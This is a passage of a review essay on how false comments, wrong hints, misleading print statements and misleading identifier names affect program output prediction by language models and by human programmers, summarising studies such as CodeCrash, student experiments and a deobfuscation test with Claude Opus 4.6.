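All three versions still return 2. A print statement does run, but it only displays its text and does not change what the function returns. Print statements are a useful comparison with comments because a simple tool can strip the comments from a program before a model sees it but would leave the print statements in place.

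The false comments and print statements are stock sentences. GPT-4o wrote candidates for eight kinds of program element, such as loops, conditions and assignments, and the researchers selected by hand which to keep, 20 for most kinds. Each sentence had to be general enough to fit any program and false in every one. The full first version of `minimumCost` contains six of them, which describe the loop as being there for clarity, the condition as a placeholder and the running total as unused.

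GPT-4o wrote each hint for a specific program. It received the program and its correct result and changed the result to a plausible wrong one. The researchers then verified that the hint was wrong.

The stock sentences are not much like the bad comments in real projects that Lam and colleagues give as their motivation. Real comments usually become wrong because somebody changed the code and forgot to update them, so they describe something the code used to do. Hardly any programmer would write that a working loop has no purpose. The wrong hints are more realistic, since an example result in a comment can easily go out of date.

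CodeCrash also has no version with true or harmless comments as a control, like the irrelevant code that Shen and colleagues added. Part of the performance drop from false comments could therefore come from clutter rather than their content. This matters less for the hints, which add only a few words to each program.

### Neutral names as a comparison

To compare false text with missing information, Lam and colleagues also replaced all the names with neutral ones such as `Var_1`. When answering directly, the 17 models lost an average of 2.4 points on CruxEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench.

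CodeCrash attributes the gap to the function names. CruxEval functions are all called `f` to begin with, while LiveCodeBench functions have names such as `minimumCost` and `alternatingSubarray`, from which a model can infer what result to expect.

Memorized answers may also explain some of the losses. The three models that lost the most on LiveCodeBench also had the highest original scores: Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 18.1 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.8 and DeepSeek V3 16.4. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the weakest, lost only 0.4. Strong models may make better use of good names, but these names belong to well-known LeetCode problems, so they may also have prompted memorized answers, as Le and colleagues' results suggest for GPT-4o. CodeCrash has no new inputs, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

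### Direct answers

False text did more harm than missing names. The table gives the average loss of the 17 models in percentage points when they answered directly:

| Change to the program | CruxEval | LiveCodeBench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| Misleading print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| Wrong hints | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
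| Dead code | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| Neutral names, dead code and convoluted conditions | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 |

Dead code means lines that never run, such as a loop that repeats zero times. It lowers performance about half as much as the false comments do, which gives a rough idea of the harm from clutter alone.

The researchers asked each question three times, and in about 96% of cases the three answers were all right or all wrong, so chance variation between runs can't explain losses of this size. The 479 LiveCodeBench questions cover only 85 programs, though, so a few unusual programs can shift the scores on that half of the benchmark.

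The averages hide large differences between models. These are the losses of six of them on LiveCodeBench, in points:

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | False comments | Print statements | Wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.8 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 32.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.8 | 28.0 | 23.2 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.0 | 34.2 | 33.2 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 64.5 | 18.8 | 15.7 | 17.2 |
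| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.7 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4 | 15.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly withstood the stock sentences, but wrong hints caused it to miss almost a third of all the questions. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the same pattern, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite one. The stock sentences make vague claims about how the code works, while a hint gives the model something it can copy straight into its answer. A model can be good at discounting only one of these, which a single score for "robustness to misleading text" would hide.

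Wrong hints lower scores far more on LiveCodeBench than on CruxEval. Lam and colleagues argue that models rely more on a hint when a program is too complex for them to follow. As with names, relying on a hint can be reasonable for a reader who can't trace the code. But the average original scores on the two benchmarks are close (about 59% for CruxEval and 54% for LiveCodeBench), so difficulty may not be the full explanation. The form of the answers could matter too. Many LeetCode functions return a single number, and 3 looks as reasonable as 2. CruxEval functions often return a string or a list, where a wrong hint may visibly conflict with the input.

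Within a family, larger models were usually less affected by false comments. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models lost 51% of their correct answers at 7 billion parameters, 37% at 14 billion, 24% at 32 billion and 15% at 72 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 models lost 25% at 8 billion, 22% at 70 billion and 10% at 405 billion. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the opposite in 2023 with exchanged built-ins. Size helped less reliably against hints. The same four Qwen models, from smallest to largest, lost 38%, 14%, 20% and 25%, so the largest lost more than the two in the middle.

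In another test on CruxEval, the researchers varied the share of possible places in a program that received a false comment, from none to all. The accuracy of the Qwen models tested fell as the share rose, and it fell faster for the smaller models. The harm therefore accumulated across comments rather than coming from a single one.

### Why step-by-step prompting helps against hints more than print statements

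With step-by-step prompting, average accuracy on the original programs rose from about 57% to 78%, and the losses changed as follows:

| Change to the program | Direct, points lost | Step by step, points lost | Direct, relative loss | Step by step, relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False comments | 13.5 | 11.0 | 24% | 15% |
| Misleading print statements | 13.3 | 14.6 | 24% | 20% |
| Wrong hints | 11.1 | 4.6 | 20% | 6% |
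| Neutral names, dead code and convoluted conditions | 14.0 | 10.7 | 25% | 15% |

Lam and colleagues report an average relative loss of 23.2% for direct answers and 13.8% with step-by-step prompting. These figures match the plain averages of the four rows, one of which involves no false statements. Without that row, the averages are 22.7% and 13.5%.

Step-by-step prompting helped most against wrong hints. A hint gives a final result, which a model doesn't need once it has worked out the result itself. With this prompting, hints no longer reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on LiveCodeBench. Some models still lost a good deal of accuracy, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which fell by 13.8 points on the same benchmark.

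Print statements were unusual in that models lost more points to them with step-by-step prompting than without it, although the relative loss shrank slightly. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 76% to 34% on LiveCodeBench. The likely reason is that a model tracing a program line by line can skip comments but has to process print statements, which are real instructions. It writes out the false message as one of its steps, and the message becomes part of its reasoning.

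In one example, a function counts how often each character appears in a string and returns the counts. For "URW rNB", which has seven different characters, the correct output is a list of seven ones. Just before its last line, the function prints a false message that it outputs an empty list. Qwen2.5-72B copied this message into its trace, then built the correct table of counts, but still answered with an empty list and gave the message as its reason.

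False comments can mislead a model without appearing in its reasoning. GPT-4o correctly traced a function that collects items into a dictionary, but then concluded that the line adding the items had no effect, as a false comment on that line claimed. Its written reasoning never referred to the comments, so someone checking it would see the mistake but not where it came from.

In the third example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to find the longest stretch of [2, 3, 4, 3, 4] in which the numbers alternately go up and down by one. Its trace reached the correct length of 4 at the last step, but it then gave the final value as 3, the number in the hint. Without the hint, it wrote the same steps and answered 4.

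In all three cases the model gave the wrong answer that the false text supplied, so they pass a directional test. But they are hand-picked, and the accuracy scores alone don't show how many of the other errors would pass. It would be easy to count how often a wrong answer equals the hint, or how often models answered with zero or an empty list after a stock sentence describing that result. Lam and colleagues describe two habits behind the errors. Their conference slides call these distractibility, where false text diverts the reasoning, and rationalization, where a model builds a justification for the hint.

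### Telling models to ignore the comments

The obvious remedy is to tell the model that the comments don't count. Lam and colleagues added an instruction to ignore comments and anything else in the snippet that is not code, and tested it on LiveCodeBench with three of the stronger models. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and prompt | Original | False comments | False comments, told to ignore them | Wrong hints | Wrong hints, told to ignore them |
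|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, direct | 67.78 | 39.74 | 41.75 | 47.67 | 47.81 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 64.51 | 45.72 | 45.93 | 47.32 | 46.76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, direct | 54.91 | 47.95 | 48.02 | 32.64 | 32.50 |
| DeepSeek V3, step by step | 92.07 | 70.15 | 82.05 | 89.98 | 94.57 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94.36 | 87.47 | 89.35 | 94.78 | 94.57 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, step by step | 90.40 | 85.39 | 86.01 | 82.67 | 84.34 |

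For direct answers the instruction did next to nothing. The largest gain was 2 points, out of the 28 that DeepSeek V3 had lost.

An instruction to ignore the comments leaves them in the prompt, where they still affect how the model processes the surrounding code. A model that answers directly has no intermediate step in which to set the comments aside. Step-by-step prompting provides one, because the model can write out a trace that contains only the program's instructions. This explanation fits the table, although the experiment doesn't test it.

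The remedy only partly worked, even when the models wrote out a trace. DeepSeek V3 recovered about 12 of the 22 points it had lost to false comments, GPT-4o about 2 of 7, and Qwen less than 1 of 5. This may be because a comment can change a trace's conclusion even if the trace never mentions it, as in the GPT-4o example. With hints and the instruction, DeepSeek scored 94.57%, which is higher than its score on the original programs. But the difference is 12 questions and each model had only one attempt per question, so it may mean little.

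The researchers tried only one wording, and a more explicit one might do better. A developer who only needs a program's result can also avoid the problem by removing the comments or, better, by running the code. When the question is about what the program is for, removing comments discards useful information, since most comments are true. It also leaves the print statements in place, and their text may be part of what the program is supposed to do.

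### Reasoning models and wrong hints

o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reason at length before they answer, so the researchers gave them the ordinary direct-answer prompt. They ran o3-mini at its low and high effort settings, which control how much it reasons. Changes in accuracy are in points, and the last column gives the average number of reasoning tokens on the original programs and on those with hints:

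| Model | Original accuracy (%) | False comments | Print statements | Wrong hints | Tokens, original → hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CruxEval** | | | | | |
| o3-mini, low | 97.6 | −4.3 | −1.0 | −10.9 | 213 → 366 |
| o3-mini, high | 98.1 | −3.5 | +0.9 | −13.1 | 1,311 → 3,108 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.4 | −3.4 | −0.4 | −2.3 | 922 → 2,216 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3 | −3.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 1,391 → 2,657 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
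| o3-mini, low | 99.0 | −12.3 | −3.6 | −19.6 | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high | 100.0 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −28.4 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

Print statements, which lowered scores so much with step-by-step prompting, had almost no effect here. False comments lowered every model's score by 3 to 4 points on CruxEval and by 3 to 12 on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues interpret the difference between comments and print statements as a sign that these models still treat comments as an authority on what the code does.

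DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always kept to their own result when a hint contradicted it, but their reasoning was about two to three times as long as on the original programs. A wrong comment of five words can therefore lengthen the reasoning this much without changing the answer.

o3-mini is the exception. At high effort it answered all 479 LiveCodeBench questions correctly on the original programs and then lost 28 points, or 136 questions, when each program had one wrong hint. At low effort it lost fewer, although it reasoned for less than a tenth as long. More reasoning reduced its losses to false comments on LiveCodeBench and increased its losses to hints.

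One possible cause is the 20,000-token length limit the researchers set for o3-mini. Some runs with hints reached it, and a run that stops there may never give an answer. But the limit can't explain most of the loss. If all 136 lost questions had used 20,000 tokens, the average would have been at least 5,700 tokens, but it was 3,767.

Lam and colleagues suggest that reasoning can amplify confusion when a model starts from a contradiction. That fits the result for o3-mini but not for DeepSeek-R1, which was given the same contradictions and reasoned for a similar length. A difference in training seems a more likely explanation. o3-mini may have learned to give more weight to what the user supplies, in which case further reasoning would give it more chances to find a reading of the program that produces the hinted value. The experiment cannot test this.

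On CruxEval, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote more as the share of places with false comments rose from none to all, with its average reasoning growing from 1,391 to 1,814 tokens. Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary model prompted to work step by step, wrote slightly less, going from 295 to 275 tokens. Lam and colleagues think that QwQ-32B worked through each contradiction, while Qwen2.5-72B passed over the comments and sometimes reached a conclusion before analyzing the code.

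### The run that ended in "Hmm"

On four of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions with hints, QwQ-32B did not settle on its own result and generated more than 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues analyzed one of these runs in detail.

The program looks for three numbers in a list, not necessarily adjacent, where the middle one is larger than the other two. It returns the smallest possible sum of three such numbers, or −1 if there are none. For the input [6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5], the answer is −1, because the numbers fall to 3 and then rise, so none has smaller numbers on both sides. The hint gave the return value as 12.

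QwQ-32B traced the loop twice and got −1 both times before it mentioned the hint. It then noticed the hinted answer, 12, and rechecked its work and the meaning of the loop's condition, but still got −1. Next it searched for combinations of numbers that add up to 12, as the input's 3, 4 and 5 do, and from then on it tried to justify 12 as the answer. Finally it wrote that it was confused and repeated "Hmm" for more than 12,000 tokens, until the run hit its limit.

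The researchers call this reasoning collapse. They counted words such as "hmm", "wait" and "perhaps" during the run and found that the running total grew with the square of the run's length, so the words became steadily more frequent. The fit has an R² of 0.9991, but a high R² is less meaningful here because a running total can only go up and tends to form a smooth curve that is easy to fit. The data also come from a single run.

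Lam and colleagues compare the collapse to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs conflict, and say it is not a low-level glitch. The early part of the run supports them, since the doubts began when the model noticed the hint. But the ending may be the repetition that language models can fall into when they generate very long texts, especially with little randomness. The study generally used a temperature of 0.2, which makes a model choose its most probable next token most of the time. If the researchers also used it for QwQ-32B, it may have contributed to the endless repetition.

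The four runs are less than 1% of the questions, but they account for most of the accuracy this model lost to hints on LiveCodeBench. The loss was 1.04 points, or five questions.

### When false comments raised the scores

CruxEval also has a reverse task, input prediction, in which a model sees a function and a result and must find any input that produces that result. When models answered directly, wrong hints (comments containing an incorrect function call) lowered the average score by 12.6 points, but the stock false comments raised it by 2.2 points and the print statements by 0.3. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained the most points from false comments, going from 57.6% to 63.5%.

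One example shows how a false comment can help. The function takes a text and a string of rules. The rule `@` reverses the text, `~` converts it to uppercase, and any other character removes the last character of the text if that character is the same. The model has to find an input for which the function returns 'HI~'.

On the clean program, GPT-4o proposed the text 'hi~' with the rules '~@'. The first rule gives 'HI~', but the second reverses it to '~IH', so the answer is wrong. With false comments in the code, GPT-4o noted that according to the comments most operations don't affect the result, and it looked for rules that would trigger none of the steps. Such rules leave the text 'HI~' unchanged, so the answer is right.

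Most of the stock sentences claim that some part of the code does nothing. In output prediction, the claim is false for the given input, and a model that follows it gets the answer wrong. In input prediction, the model chooses the input and can often pick one that makes the claim true. Such inputs are the easiest solutions, and the false comments point the model toward them.

Lam and colleagues call this a shortcut and conclude that a correct answer on this task is poor evidence that a model has followed the program's logic. A clever programmer might also choose an input that leaves the loop with nothing to do, so the shortcut isn't necessarily a sign of poor understanding. But their conclusion about the task still holds, because a model can solve many of its questions with very little tracing. The gain mostly vanished with step-by-step prompting, and false comments then changed the score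 by only 0.3 points.

Hints still hurt input prediction when models wrote out their steps. The average loss was 7.9 points, compared with 4.0 for hints on CruxEval in output prediction. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model specialized in code, lost 27.1 points with direct answers and 26.1 with step-by-step prompting. Tracing the code leads to the right value in output prediction, but it doesn't automatically expose a wrong hint in input prediction. The model has to run the suggested call and compare the result with the target output, and it may skip this check if the suggestion looks right.

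### Newer models

No one seems to have published results on how false comments affect output prediction by models released in 2026. In April 2026, the GitHub description of Lam and colleagues' project still mentioned 17 models and named none from that year. Two experiments on 2026 models are closely related. Gheyi and colleagues found that added comments hardly changed GPT-5.4's verdicts on Java edits, but they did not ask the model to predict a program's output. The other experiment tested Claude Opus 4.6 on obfuscated JavaScript with wrong comments.

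The CruxEval results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro give some reason to expect that the outcome would depend on whether a model reasons first. Most of the accuracy loss in CodeCrash occurred when models answered directly, and several current models still do so unless a developer turns reasoning on. For models that reason, print statements and vague comments would probably matter little on programs this short. The effect of hints is harder to predict, because o3-mini lost 28 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost less than 1, although both are reasoning models released within weeks of each other.

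## The same misleading names put to human programmers and to models

The experiments described so far include no human scores to compare with the models' losses. Programmers also rely on names, and misleading ones can lead even professionals to wrong conclusions. Two linked studies in 2026 gave the same 20 functions, with the same misleading names, first to students and then to small language models.

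### Beacons and the search for bugs

In research on how people read code, a beacon is a familiar feature that hints at what a program is for. Two lines that swap neighboring values inside a loop are a beacon for sorting, and so is the function name `sort`. Experienced programmers guess the purpose from a few beacons and then look for details that confirm the guess, which is faster than understanding the code line by line. Misleading beacons cause the false first impressions that Shen and colleagues mention in their review of human research.

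Good names speed up the search for bugs. In *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt had 72 professional C# developers look for errors in 15-line functions. Each developer saw one function with whole words as names, one with three-letter abbreviations and one with single letters. In one function, the faulty line added each curly brace the function found to the wrong list. With single-letter names, the line was `c.Add(f)` instead of `d.Add(f)`.

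The median time to find an error was 85 seconds with words, 99 with abbreviations and 100 with single letters. The researchers reported that whole words increased the number of errors found per minute by 20%. Abbreviations helped no more than single letters, so name length alone can't explain the gain. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, a study of 88 Java developers, participants found errors about 14% sooner with longer, descriptive names than with shorter, vaguer ones. The descriptive names gave no advantage when the developers searched for syntax errors, which a reader can find without understanding the program.

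### Real names that misled professionals

Both experiments compared good names with less informative ones. Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, came across misleading names by accident. They took six methods from widely used Java libraries, replaced each method's own name with `xxx`, and asked nine professional developers to explain what the methods did. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start. The others saw a, b, c and so on at first, and received the real names in two steps, after answering or spending ten minutes on the method.

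Names helped a great deal for three of the methods. Developers who had them from the start needed 2 to 15 minutes, while those who began with letters in place of names needed 7 to 22. For two other methods, names had the opposite effect. One of these methods takes a text and two strings called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and replaces individual characters in the text. Given 'hello', 'hl' and 'ab', it changes every h to a and every l to b, and returns 'aebbo'. Two of the four developers who saw the names from the start thought it replaced one whole string with another, which would leave 'hello' unchanged because it does not contain 'hl'. Everyone who began with letters understood the method correctly.

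The other method shortens a text by cutting out its middle, and uses a variable called `targetSting` (a typo for "string") that holds a number. One developer who had the original names gave up after 21 minutes, and another gave a wrong answer. Again, all the developers who began with letters in place of those names succeeded.

These groups are tiny, and the developers who began with letters had sometimes seen some of the real names by the time they answered. The order in which developers saw the names and the code may explain the difference. Someone who sees `searchChars` before studying the loop tends to read the code as doing what the name suggests, while someone who has already studied the loop can interpret the name based on what the code does. Avidan and Feitelson observed that a first intuition was hard to change even when other beacons suggested something else.

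The experimenters had not chosen the six methods for their bad names, yet three turned out to have problematic ones. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) therefore ranks misleading code as perhaps the biggest problem in designing such experiments, since names that look fine to the experimenter can mislead the participants. Benchmarks can have the same problem, because their "original" names are not necessarily good.

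### Fifty students and twenty short functions

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested 50 computer science undergraduates on output prediction, the task used in most of the model experiments. Each student had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions with pencil and paper. The researchers took ten Python and ten JavaScript functions, all shorter than 15 lines, from a multilingual version of HumanEval.

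Each function came in five versions, and no student saw the same function twice. Besides the original, there was a version with neutral names such as `var_bc5a` and one with misleading names from unrelated projects. A function called `fibfib`, for example, became `smoothArea`, and its input `n` became `_lastNSecs`. The fourth version kept the names but scrambled the control flow, the order in which a program's steps run. The summing function from the earlier examples might then look like this:

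```python
def myFunct(numbers):
    state = 0
    while state < 3:
        if state == 0:
            total = 0
            state = 1
        elif state == 1:
            for number in numbers:
                total = total + number
            state = 2
        else:
            return total
```

The fifth version combined scrambled control flow with neutral names. These are the percentages of correct answers, from 600 answers in all:

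| Version | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 37.5 | 43.3 | 40.5 |
| Neutral names | 52.5 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Misleading names | 50.0 | 26.2 | 38.0 |
| Scrambled control flow | 42.6 | 25.8 | 34.1 |
| Scrambled control flow and neutral names | 48.2 | 15.9 | 31.1 |

The students found the questions hard in every version. For example, `fibfib` adds the three previous numbers in a sequence to get the next, and it returns 927 for an input of 14. Only one of the twelve students who saw it with original or misleading names answered correctly. Most of the others gave small numbers such as 3, 5 or 15, which suggests that they guessed.

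Averaged over both languages, misleading names lowered the students' accuracy by 2.4 points, or about three answers out of 121. Accuracy fell by 17 points in JavaScript but rose by 12.5 in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names led students to guess quickly, and that removing them forced students to trace the code. The accidental findings of Avidan and Feitelson make this possible, but each figure rests on only about 60 answers. The rise in Python could well be chance, and the fall in JavaScript is only just large enough to rule out chance if every answer counts as independent. The JavaScript and Python tests also used different functions and different renaming tools.

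The baseline was also weak. In every version except the misleading one, the researchers renamed the function `myFunct`, because a name like `bubblesort` would let students skip reading the code. The students with "original names" therefore lacked what is often the best clue, so the table probably understates how much good names help people.

Students spent 140 seconds on average on the original versions and about a minute more on the changed ones. In most versions, correct answers came sooner than wrong ones, as one would expect if able students are both faster and more accurate. With misleading names, however, correct answers took longer than wrong ones in both languages. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the color of a word's ink when the word names a different color. On their account, students who answered quickly trusted the names,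 while those who slowed down avoided being misled. Since students chose their own pace, it may also be that the more careful ones were better at this kind of question.

### The same functions for seven small models

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, who had all worked on the student experiment, then gave the 20 functions in all five versions to seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model's score in the table averages over 21 prompts, some of which cut the model off after 50 tokens. The last three rows divide the students' answers by their experience with the language in question:

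| Reader | Original | Neutral | Misleading | Scrambled control flow | Scrambled control flow and neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| No experience | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
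| Less than a year | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 | 32.8 | 33.3 |
| A year or more | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 37.5 |

The table leaves out the four weakest models, which never scored above 14%. The two strongest, both reasoning models, lost 7 points each to scrambled control flow and 12 and 11 to misleading names. The students lost 6 points to scrambled control flow and 2 to misleading names. The models seem to have had the most trouble with misleading names, and the students with scrambled control flow.

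The cut-off prompts do not explain the models' losses. The prompt that helped most models asked for a line-by-line simulation and included a worked example. Even with that prompt, misleading names lowered DeepSeek-R1-Qwen's score from 65% to 45% and SmolLM3's from 55% to 25%. Each model answered only once per function, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign in these scores that more careful reasoning made the names harmless.

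The difference between how misleading names affected DeepSeek-R1-Qwen and the students comes mainly from Python, where the students' scores are hardest to interpret. In Python, the model's score fell by 5 points with misleading names, while the students' rose by 12.5. In JavaScript, both scores fell, the model's from 58% to 38% and the students' from 43% to 26%. Both did badly on the same misnamed JavaScript functions, perhaps because of a few unlucky sets of names.

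Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also checked whether models and students found the same items hard. For the four reasoning models, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the students' was between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. For the three others it was between 0.02 and 0.10. Phi-4 Mini matched the students most closely but got at most 6% right in any version, so a model can find the same items hard as people do and still do badly at the task. Each item has only about six student answers, and that noise tends to lower all the correlations. The correlations also pool all five versions, so the agreement may reflect how long and intricate the functions are and have little to do with names.

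### The most experienced students

Students with a year or more of experience did 15 points better with misleading names than with the original ones. No other group in the table, and no model, did better with misleading names. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experts rely less on names and reason about structure.

These percentages come from few answers. They fit 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with misleading ones. At its original accuracy, the group would have had 11 correct answers out of 27, so the difference is about four answers, which chance could easily produce. If experts ignored names, their scores should have stayed level. A real improvement would mean that the false names helped them, for example because an absurd name put them on their guard.

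"Expert" also overstates these participants' experience. Of the 50 undergraduates, 15 reported at least a year of Python and 11 at least a year of JavaScript. The developers whom `searchChars` misled had 3 to 20 years of professional experience.

### Confidence under misleading names

A wrong answer does more damage if the model gives it with high confidence. To study this, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tested nine small models on a separate set of 50 programs that no person had tried. They calculated two quantities for the versions with misleading names.

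The first is how far the new names depart in meaning from the old. For each identifier, a score combined the distance between the embeddings of the old and new names with how much more suggestive the new one was. The researchers averaged this over all the names in a program. Since even a neutral name differs from the original, one of their measures subtracts that part:

- extra departure = distance from original to misleading name − distance from original to neutral name

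The second quantity is how much of a model's uncertainty fell on identifiers. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a low probability means it was unsure at that point. To locate this uncertainty, the researchers flagged the tokens that were improbable compared with the rest of the response.

For confidence they took the average log-probability of all the tokens in a response. They called an answer confidently wrong if it was incorrect and its score was at least one standard deviation above the average for its group. These are the results with misleading names:

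| Answers | Number | Correct (%) | Confidently wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth on both measures | 202 | 31.7 | 5.0 |
| Largest fifth of departures in meaning | 450 | 33.1 | 6.9 |
| Highest fifth of uncertainty at names | 450 | 36.0 | 8.4 |
| Both of the last two | 80 | 21.3 | 10.0 |

Neither names far from the original meaning nor uncertainty at the names lowered accuracy alone, but accuracy fell to 21% when both were present. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen describe this as a distinct kind of failure, in which misleading names produce confident errors only when both conditions hold. Their claim about confident errors is too strong, because the rate of these errors was already 8.4% with high uncertainty alone.

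The drop in accuracy could also have a simpler cause, a few hard programs that would lower the score whatever their names were. All 45 answers to a program (nine models with five prompts each) share the same names and so the same departure in meaning. The fifth with the largest departures therefore contains only ten programs, and the 80 answers in the last row come from ten programs at most. Comparing the same models' accuracy on those programs with the original names would settle this, but the paper does not report it.

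The confidence measure can count useless answers as very confident, because a model stuck in a loop gives each repeated token a probability close to 1. The researchers suspect that such loops explain why accuracy collapsed in the top tenth of confidence scores. The 10% rate of confidently wrong answers isn't high. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of answers would count as confident. With almost 80% of the answers wrong, about 13% would be confidently wrong even if confidence had no connection with correctness.

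Misleading names did not generally make models more confident in their wrong answers. Average confidence in those answers was lower with misleading than with neutral names on 26 of the 50 programs and higher on 24. The two models specialized in code tended to become less confident and the two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 more so, but SmolLM3, also a reasoning model, went the other way. The models didn't reason longer either. Correct answers took about 925 tokens with neutral names and 962 with misleading ones, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the program and the model. The false hints in CodeCrash, by contrast, made some reasoning models write two to three times as much. A hint states a result that conflicts with the model's own, while a name such as `smoothArea` doesn't contradict any particular number.

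### Logic for people, names for models?

That vagueness limits what the comparison can show about either programmers or models. If a function that computes 927 is named `smoothArea`, no particular wrong answer would show that a reader believed the name. Neither study tests whether wrong answers match what the names suggest, so accuracy could fall because readers believed the names or because odd names are hard to keep apart. The models' scores slightly favor the first explanation, because the two strongest models lost almost no accuracy with neutral names.

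The best evidence that people follow the logic while models follow the names comes from those two models, which lost more to false names than to tangled control flow, while the students lost more to tangled control flow. But both models are small. The four much larger models in the 2025 experiment by Le, Pham and colleagues lost about 3 or 4 points to misleading names on other programs, close to the students' 2.4. The strongest current models would probably get most of these 20 functions right under any names, since Gemini 3 Pro gets almost all of the functions in CruxEval right, and those are about as short. They would then seem to depend less on names than the students do.

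The task may matter more than whether the reader is a person or a model. The professional developers made mistakes when they had to describe a method's purpose, and the models in the Face/Off experiments also made their clearest name-driven errors when choosing descriptions. Time also matters. The students could spend several minutes on a question and slowed down when the code looked strange, which a model that answers directly cannot do. In the defect experiments, where the developers had to keep looking until they found the error, poor names only slowed them down.

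## Claude Opus 4.6 and wrong names recovered from obfuscated JavaScript

A small model that fails on a misnamed function may be unable to follow the code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on two programs that it seemed to understand. The model usually repeated wrong names that the code contradicted, often next to a comment that described the code correctly. The study is small, with one author and 3 to 6 runs (separate replies to the same prompt) per condition.

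### Names that survive obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to read. Companies use it to protect their code, and attackers use it to hide what their code does. Deobfuscation is an attempt to make the program readable again.

*JavaScript obfuscator* (Kachalov) documents a widely used free tool for JavaScript, the main language of web pages. The tool turns variable names into codes such as `_0xabc123`. By default it does not rename properties, the labeled values inside an object, because that can break a program, but it does hide their names. *CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool rewrites `chrome.cookies` as the equivalent `chrome["cookies"]`, then moves the text "cookies" to a table elsewhere in the file.

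The wrong names in the study were mostly of this kind. One program is a physics simulation that arranges a network of nodes on the screen, where nodes push each other apart and springs pull linked ones together. Part of it might look like this (both versions are simplified and invented for illustration):

```javascript
const force = config.attraction / (dist * dist);
a.vx -= force * dx / dist;
a.vx *= config.amplification;
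```

Here `dx` is how far node b lies to the right of node a, so subtracting the force pushes a away from b. The value of `attraction` is 4000, which gives a push of 10 at a distance of 20. The value of `amplification` is 0.92, so the last line takes away 8% of the node's speed. Fitting names would be `repulsion` and `damping`. After obfuscation, the same lines might read:

```javascript
const _0x5d21 = ['attraction', 'vx', 'amplification'];
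const _0x1f3e = _0x2b7a[_0x5d21[0]] / (_0x4c90 * _0x4c90);
_0x38d1[_0x5d21[1]] -= _0x1f3e * _0x6a02 / _0x4c90;
_0x38d1[_0x5d21[1]] *= _0x2b7a[_0x5d21[2]];
```

A reader can recover `attraction` exactly from the table but can only guess at `force` and `dist`, because those names are gone.

The other program uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path across a grid. In it, `penalty` replaced `heuristic` (an estimate of the remaining distance), `adjacentCost` replaced `diagonalCost`, and the names for the cells already examined and those still to be examined were swapped.

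### Correct names in readable code

When the code was readable, Opus 4.6 overrode the wrong names in every test. It caught inverted names by following the plus and minus signs, and it caught swapped node and link names by looking at each object's properties. It also dismissed false comments and other planted text in all seven tests that contained them. *JsDeObsBench* (Chen, Jin and Lin, 2025) notes that obfuscation tools commonly strip comments, so false ones would rarely reach a deobfuscator.

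These were single runs in Claude Code, where the model can also execute commands. The repeated runs on obfuscated code used the model without tools. This difference probably doesn't explain the results, since one Claude Code run on the obfuscated physics program also kept all of the roughly ten wrong names.

### Wrong names beside correct comments

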